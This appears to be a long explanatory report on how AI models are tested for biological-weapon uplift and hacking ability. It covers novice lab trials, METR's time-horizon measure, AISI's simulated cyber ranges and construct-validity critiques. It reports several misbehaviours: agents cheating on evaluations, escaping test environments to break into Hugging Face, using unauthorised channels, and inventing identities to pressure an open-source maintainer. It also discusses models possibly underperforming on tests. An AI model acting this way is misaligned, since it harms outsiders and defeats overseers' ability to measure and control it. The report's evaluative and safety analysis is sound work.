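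In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, also as a precaution. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, and results like those on the virology test had influenced their recent decisions.

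A few weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about biology tests. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had reached the top of the scale on nearly all the published sets. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether four of the companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had run any biology tests.

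Sceptics object that making a virus requires manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The review takes both objections seriously, and the companies' tests hardly addressed either. Ho and Berg therefore found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought the tests covered enough of the process to make the risk plausible. They judged Anthropic's decision largely justified.

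That position is consistent because it involves two different questions. Peppin and colleagues ask whether anyone has shown that models increase the risk, while Anthropic, under its policy, asked whether it could show that they did not. On the same test results, the answer to both is no. For months Anthropic could neither show that its models increased the risk nor rule it out, and Karnofsky, by then working there, later counted this as a flaw in the design of such commitments.

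### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The manual skill that sceptics emphasised could only be tested in a laboratory. Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran such a trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The researchers consulted the Forum on the trial's design, but it had no authority over the design.

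Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using such models. The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each, on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus, with a stand-in for a dangerous one. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and the only laboratory training they received was in safety. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

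The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models made people less likely to succeed, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial's size by assuming success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, both below the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for.

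The group with models did better on other measures, including four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in keeping a culture of cells alive, a basic laboratory skill, at which 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was significant. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these the completion rate was higher in the group with models.

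After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter fewer successes) to 2.62. The estimated probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. They concluded that the AI models had not substantially increased the completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit, and they warned against reading their estimate as a worst case.

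How reassuring this result is depends on how large an effect one fears. For the models of mid-2025, an average fivefold gain per task, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of an effect that would matter, looks very unlikely, but a doubling remains quite possible. The absolute chance of success is also uncertain. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, a range that includes the 10% chance of success at which Karnofsky drew his line for the novice.

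Completing the core tasks also involved much less than making a weapon. The organisers had chosen the site, built the laboratory and stocked the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, so the results would overstate what a novice could do alone. But participants had eight weeks, could not study at home and were working for an hourly wage and a bonus, which could make the results understate what a determined attacker could do. Ho and Berg had predicted errors in both directions, because a trial may supply what an attacker would struggle to get, while an attacker may have more time and determination.

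The trial provides even less evidence about people who are not novices. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such attackers could employ trained scientists, who would recognise bad advice and have the manual skills that most of Active Site's participants were still learning. In that year's system cards, the company treated CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, as reached, but judged that its models had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

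### Why questions and benches disagree

A second study makes it less likely that the laboratory result was disappointing because the models were old by the time it appeared. Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices using models of the same generation, but on problems they could solve at a computer. Some were question sets such as the virology test, and others were long written or programming tasks.

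| | At a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | In a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Comparison | Internet only | Internet only |
| Gain with models | 4.16 times as accurate | 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The two intervals only just miss overlapping, so the difference need not be due to newer models. The studies also measured different things, and a ratio has less room to grow where people already do well without help. Since 55.3% of the internet group kept their cells alive, even a perfect success rate with models would have been only 1.8 times as high. That ceiling does not apply to the three core tasks, where hardly anyone succeeded and a large gain would have been visible.

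The study by Zhang and colleagues also has weaknesses. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, worked through the written and multiple-choice questions. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models. Everyone knew whether they had access to a model, and those without one may have tried less hard.

Even at a computer, the novices did not use the models to full effect. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, compared with 22% for specialists. The latest models score about twice as high as those novices when working alone, partly because they are newer than the models the novices used. Besides asking the right question, a novice has to recognise a wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues suspected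 that beginners often cannot. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for analysis, and those who used the models more were no more successful at keeping cells alive.

Hong and colleagues also suspected that written advice is a poor way to teach manual work. Participants with and without access to models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less confident that the models helped, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works.

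But the models had also given bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that they often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND from November 2026, went through the transcripts and notebooks to see how much this mattered. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do at a computer, before doing the laboratory work.

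Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 people with models who requested materials used the wrong ones in their last attempt, and that four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose choices could have worked, of whom 12 completed the task, a 41% success rate in the lab. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which would imply a success rate of 21%, so most of them seemed to have failed in the lab. But many of the 56 had asked for several items that merely included the right ones.

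The 41% is probably too high for everyone else, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the analysis shows that some of what looked like poor lab technique was the result of wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions much better, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger effect.

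A lack of manual skill may also be less of a barrier to misuse than many people assume. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article by SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not rely on inexperience for protection. The laboratory trial's cell culture results support this argument, but nearly all participants failed the other core tasks.

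SecureBio writes question tests, so it has an interest in defending their value. But its paper *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* concedes that trials with human participants would be the strongest evidence, and claims only that question tests have a specific and important place below them. SecureBio's staff are also working on evidence that falls between the two. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai describes efforts to check in laboratories whether protocols written by AI work. Such a check can show that the instructions are correct, but not whether a beginner could follow them.

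No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models from 2026. Repeating Active Site's trial with these models would help to distinguish between the explanations. If wrong advice held people back, many more should now complete the core tasks. If most still fail despite correct advice, the sceptics' argument about manual skill will look much stronger, and high scores on virology questions will be a poor guide to what a novice can do.

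## What tests of hacking and autonomous work have found

Tests of hacking can be much more realistic than tests of biological attacks, because a model can break into a purpose-built network without hurting anybody. Evaluators can also compare their hacking results with real events, whereas they cannot check their biology trials against a real attack. In 2026, AI agents (models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps) broke into organisations' systems without their consent. Evaluators were testing those agents at the time, so the tests caused real harm, but the break-ins also give evaluators a way to check the test results.

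### Measuring tasks in human time

METR summarizes what an agent can do on its own with a single number, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses experts' estimates.

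The model then makes six independent attempts at every task. METR searches the records for cheating, which it normally counts as failure, and fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. If a person needs time t, the curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is two hours and k is 1. The model would then have a 67% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour task. It would reach 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes or less, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

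A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

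The experts METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knew the code would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained and can be scored by a program. Most office work is messier, and METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks. This difference matters less for hacking than for many other jobs, because an intruder either gets the protected file or does not.

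### How far the series goes

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. Five of the results show the trend.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
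| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current figures differ somewhat from these, but the growth is far too large for such corrections to matter much. Even measured from the top of GPT-4's interval to the bottom of Opus 4.5's, the horizon grew about 25-fold in under three years.

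The pace is less certain. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Its earlier set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one early version of GPT-4 by 57%. A forecast from the trend therefore depends on which tasks METR included and which year the trend line starts. The trend through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In a forum post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that their own forecasts for that year already looked much too conservative a month after they made them.

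METR also began to run out of difficult tasks. The new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even this set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

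The next problem was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup (METR 2026). In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how these attempts are scored.

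| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put the model level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The usual rule, which counts a shortcut as a failure, makes a model look too weak if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the shortcut as a success credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

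METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement is sensible and probably correct, but it relied on an extrapolation and the developer's own numbers, even though METR had built the test to measure such abilities directly. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

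### A simulated attack on a company network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, completed them in 73% of attempts.

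Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a "cyber range" called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network on which a model must carry out a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

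In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may not differ on this range at all. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, gives better evidence of progress. The earlier version never finished it, and the newer one finished it in three of ten attempts.

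The simulated network is an easier target than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and it lacks some common security tools. The model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without help once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, scores were still rising at the largest budget AISI tried, 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) per attempt, so an attacker who could afford more might achieve more with the same model.

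AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking, at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that they doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. AISI calculated from METR's data that horizons for software work had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two teams found a similar pace with different tasks, although they tested some of the same models and share some problems. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

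Later in 2026, AISI compared open models, which anyone can download, with leading companies' closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, keeping a model like Mythos Preview from the public delays general access to its abilities by less than a year.

### Agents in real systems

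In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, the company's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The agents had also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and communicated through unauthorised channels.

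The agents seem to have been trying to improve their test result. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's investigation, reported that they were looking through the company's datasets for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

OpenAI's investigation reflects badly on the company's supervision. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first appeared more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face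 Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

OpenAI did not know at first whom its agents had attacked. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The assignment therefore excluded most of the months of missed warnings.

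At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models was Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

AISI had its own incident in the same week. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes an evaluation in which seven models attempted simulated attacks in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic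 on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents never broke out of a closed environment. In a number of runs, AISI's faulty instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits. This explains part of the behaviour, though some agents with correct instructions did the same. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

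The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. That is hard to believe in AISI's case, because AISI is a public body with no model to sell and was disclosing its own errors.

### What the tests had led people to expect

In April, AISI found that a model could complete a long attack in a simulation, and three months later OpenAI's agents did something comparable outside one. AISI's result was therefore a reasonable guide to what models could do, and it is difficult to argue that scores on artificial networks have no bearing on real ones. The match is loose, though, because OpenAI's agents ran mainly on a model that AISI had not tested in April. One successful break-in also does not show how often such an attack would work.

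In AISI's incident, the attempt on the open-source project failed because a person looked at the code and distrusted it. The simulated network has no human defenders, so its results could accurately reflect an agent's technical skill and still overstate the agent's chances against a target where people are paying attention.

Earlier tests of propensity had been reassuring. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement of December 2025, said that no models in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That may have been true of the 2025 models, but it was a poor guide to how models behaved the following summer. AISI admits that it kept open internet access as its default for too long while models improved.

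Cheating would have been a better warning. On 26 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at a record rate, and on 21 July AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Both groups had been treating cheating partly as a measurement problem. But a model that steals an answer from a test file is behaving much like one that looks for the answer in another company's datasets, though the consequences for outsiders are very different.

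METR was encouraged by what the cheating implied about safety. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI reported the incidents, which METR called "a reassuring sign" that the company would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR also cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models. But by then the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack had been present at OpenAI for over a month, and the attack followed within three weeks. These events fit better with METR's warning in the same post that an evaluation before release cannot validate a monitoring system without deep access to the company.

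None of this refutes METR's judgement that such models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR had earlier assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, for two dangers, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication". ARC had already tested GPT-4 for the second. The July incidents were much smaller than either of these dangers.

These tests provide some of the evidence that the older argument about power-seeking lacked. At OpenAI and AISI, agents acquired access or false identities because these were useful for an assigned task, and AISI says this kind of goal-directed deception was "largely theoretical" until recently. But the tests give almost no support to the claim Thorstad attacks, that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, because these agents were trying to finish a test.

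### How often, and did the model know?

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model does this, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of these out-of-task actions were part of a single sustained effort.

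Anthropic tried to isolate the model's contribution by replaying the transcript from a particular point and having different models continue it. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. This is good evidence that the models differ. The 83% applies only to runs that have reached that point, so the rate over whole evaluations could be far lower.

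The model's attack would reveal little about how it treats real people if it believed everything was a simulation. AISI's first analysis of this possibility had mixed results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers then rebuilt the evaluation with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent behaviour in models from other developers.

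This weakens the excuse but does not settle what the model took to be real when it acted. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The rule is practical because, without it, a model's claim to have suspected a test could excuse any bad result.

### Making the tests safer

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to take precautions against the model itself. Three years later, two leading companies and a government institute failed to contain models they were testing for dangerous capabilities. AISI had published a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can break out of a closed environment, but its own agents didn't need to break out because they already had internet access.

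AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to justify internet access for each test, monitor agents while they ran, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. It also added checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. By 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made the promised changes and could resume most of its testing.

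Safer tests may reveal less about capability. AISI had given its agents internet access because human attackers have it, and an agent tested under strict controls may perform worse than it would for a criminal. AISI hopes that finer controls will preserve most of the realism. Evaluators can also simulate the outside world and its people and observe what the agent does to them. In September, AISI reported that in such simulations GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

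The incidents are also a reason to test models earlier. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests during training as well as before release, but the best-known results, from GPT-4 onwards, have accompanied products about to go on sale. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, and a test of the finished product comes too late to prevent that kind of harm. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) accordingly warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

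## Whether the tests measure the danger they name

Without real attacks to compare a biology test with, evaluators can judge it only by its design and its agreement with other tests. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty measuring qualities such as personality, and critics of AI evaluations have adopted two of their terms. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test conditions.

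Critics who call a dangerous-capability test invalid may mean that answering questions is not the same as causing harm, that a reassuring result relies on unstated assumptions, that outsiders cannot check such a result, or that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Some of these complaints suggest that models are more dangerous than their scores imply, and others suggest that they are less dangerous, so critics who agree that the tests are bad can want opposite things.

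### From an idea to a number

Researchers once compared language models mainly by their accuracy on a shared task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how attention then shifted to broader capabilities and critics began to question whether the tasks measured those capabilities.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI poses the same problem as measuring ideology or democracy in the social sciences. The concept is abstract, people disagree about what it means, and nobody can observe it directly. Social scientists start with a background concept, which is everything people might mean by the word. They narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition of which observable things count. Then they build instruments, such as tasks and scoring rules, to produce measurements.

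In the debate about biological weapons, the background concept is help for a would-be attacker, which could mean anything from explaining a textbook to supervising months of laboratory work. Karnofsky's description of the novice comes close to a systematised concept because it specifies a budget, a deadline and a minimum chance of success. SecureBio's virology questions and Active Site's laboratory trial are instruments, and the virologists' 22.1% and the novices' 5.2% are measurements.

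Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. Several mathematics benchmarks are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, for example, but one was designed with problem-solving in mind and another with contributions to research. Scores on some benchmarks also correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

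Companies made a similar jump when they wrote of "meaningfully improved assistance" and then chose a set of questions before defining the phrase. Without a definition, a company can't tell which result to believe when two tests disagree. The virology questions are a fairly direct measure of the danger that a model supplies expert knowledge, but the laboratory trial comes much closer to measuring the danger that a novice completes the work. A definition written separately from the test also lets more people criticise it, including biosecurity experts who can't read the test's code.

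Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. Five of them help show the strengths and weaknesses of SecureBio's virology test.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | The virology test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | Yes, the questions describe practical problems in a laboratory |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept? | Only some; it leaves out manual work, obtaining materials and releasing a weapon |
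| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Not closely; models helped novices far more at a computer than in a laboratory |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Unclear; a high score may partly reflect general skill at hard questions |
| Predictive | Does it predict anything outside the test? | Evaluators have no real attacks to check it against |

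The virology test is thus a good measure of only one ingredient of the danger. SecureBio would probably not object, since Cai explains that the organisation designs each test to measure one specific capability and then combines the results. This works if the tests have different gaps. But question sets all leave out bench work, so a company learns nothing about it by adding a fourth or fifth set.

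When two tests disagree, the reason can also be hard to identify. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven choices an evaluator makes, including the setting, task type, duration and scoring method, and illustrates them with three real evaluations of biological threats. If two such evaluations differ in several of these choices, any of those differences could explain why the results differ.

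Tests of what models tend to do are also hard to interpret, because the same act can have several explanations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out a rubric for grading such studies. To earn the best grade for construct validity, researchers have to distinguish, for example, strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and address other explanations such as memorisation or obedience to instructions. ARC's TaskRabbit run would do badly, since the researchers had supplied the false name. AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 would do better, because AISI tested the rival explanation that the model believed everything was a simulation.

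### How common the weaknesses are

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts looked for these weaknesses in 445 academic papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

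One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on AIME does not predict how accurately it calculates with larger numbers. A biology test could fail in the same way if its designers picked questions because they were easy to grade.

The review is weaker evidence about dangerous-capability tests because it covers papers from academic conferences and may miss tests that companies release without peer review. Bean and colleagues also praise one set of these tests, published in 2024 by Mary Phuong and others at Google DeepMind, for using a clear definition to guide the tasks. Phuong's team ran tasks repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from answers the model rarely produced, so it could do tasks that it usually failed. An average score would hide this ability,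 which matters for misuse because an attacker may be able to try a hundred times.

### Learning from accidents

*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares AI testing with older fields and finds it immature. Its contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. The paper calls for AI evaluation to become a science, with instruments that give consistent results, findings that generalise, and methods that improve over time.

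In car safety, the accident record improved both the tests and the definition of a safe car. The industry first blamed drivers for accidents and responded with driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, so attention moved to the car's "crashworthiness". European regulators later broadened that idea to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Medicine has a similar feedback loop. After reports of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, American health authorities issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

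By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Weidinger and colleagues recommend monitoring systems after release and using the results to correct the earlier tests.

Calibrating a test against real harms works when those harms are frequent and limited, such as bad legal references. It helps much less with engineered pandemics, because even a few would be too many. Evaluators of catastrophic risks have to learn from lesser events, such as failed attempts at misuse and agents that exceed their instructions. AISI did this in 2026, when it redesigned its hacking tests after its own agents acted against outsiders.

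Disagreement between tests can also be useful. Weidinger and colleagues point out that early thermometers gave different readings, and that scientists improved both their instruments and their understanding of temperature by trying to reconcile them. Something similar has begun in biology, where the conflict between the question sets and Active Site's laboratory trial led SecureBio and RAND to a specific cause, the wrong choice of materials, that neither kind of test had revealed alone.

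*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends that evaluators routinely define the construct in advance, look for agreement between several instruments, compare the scores with outside criteria and inspect individual failures. These steps would probably answer most of the criticism of the tests' construct validity, though a company about to release a model may not have time for all of them.

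### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine how developers get from a failed test to a claim of safety. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In their account, evaluators list the ways in which a model could cause harm, design a proxy task for each, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can't, they treat it as unlikely to be dangerous. This conclusion requires three assumptions:

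1. The evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one.
3. The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

A developer that also wants to vouch for its next model needs seven more assumptions. One is that a milder ability, which serves as a warning, will appear before the dangerous one, early enough for somebody to notice and react. Barnett and Thiergart object that both abilities might arise at once from a common cause.

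They think the three assumptions about existing models might be defensible when the danger is misuse by people. An evaluator testing for misuse only has to be better than the attackers at finding and using the model's abilities. Developers can give evaluators this advantage by letting them fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download.

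For a model that acts on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify the assumptions about proxy tasks and elicitation. Evaluators would have to find everything the model could do, including things that would not occur to a human, and the model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

A month later the pair published *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, which contains their best example. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With different tools, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing of the current kind, even if it were more thorough, could not put an upper bound on what a model can do.

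### How far the argument goes

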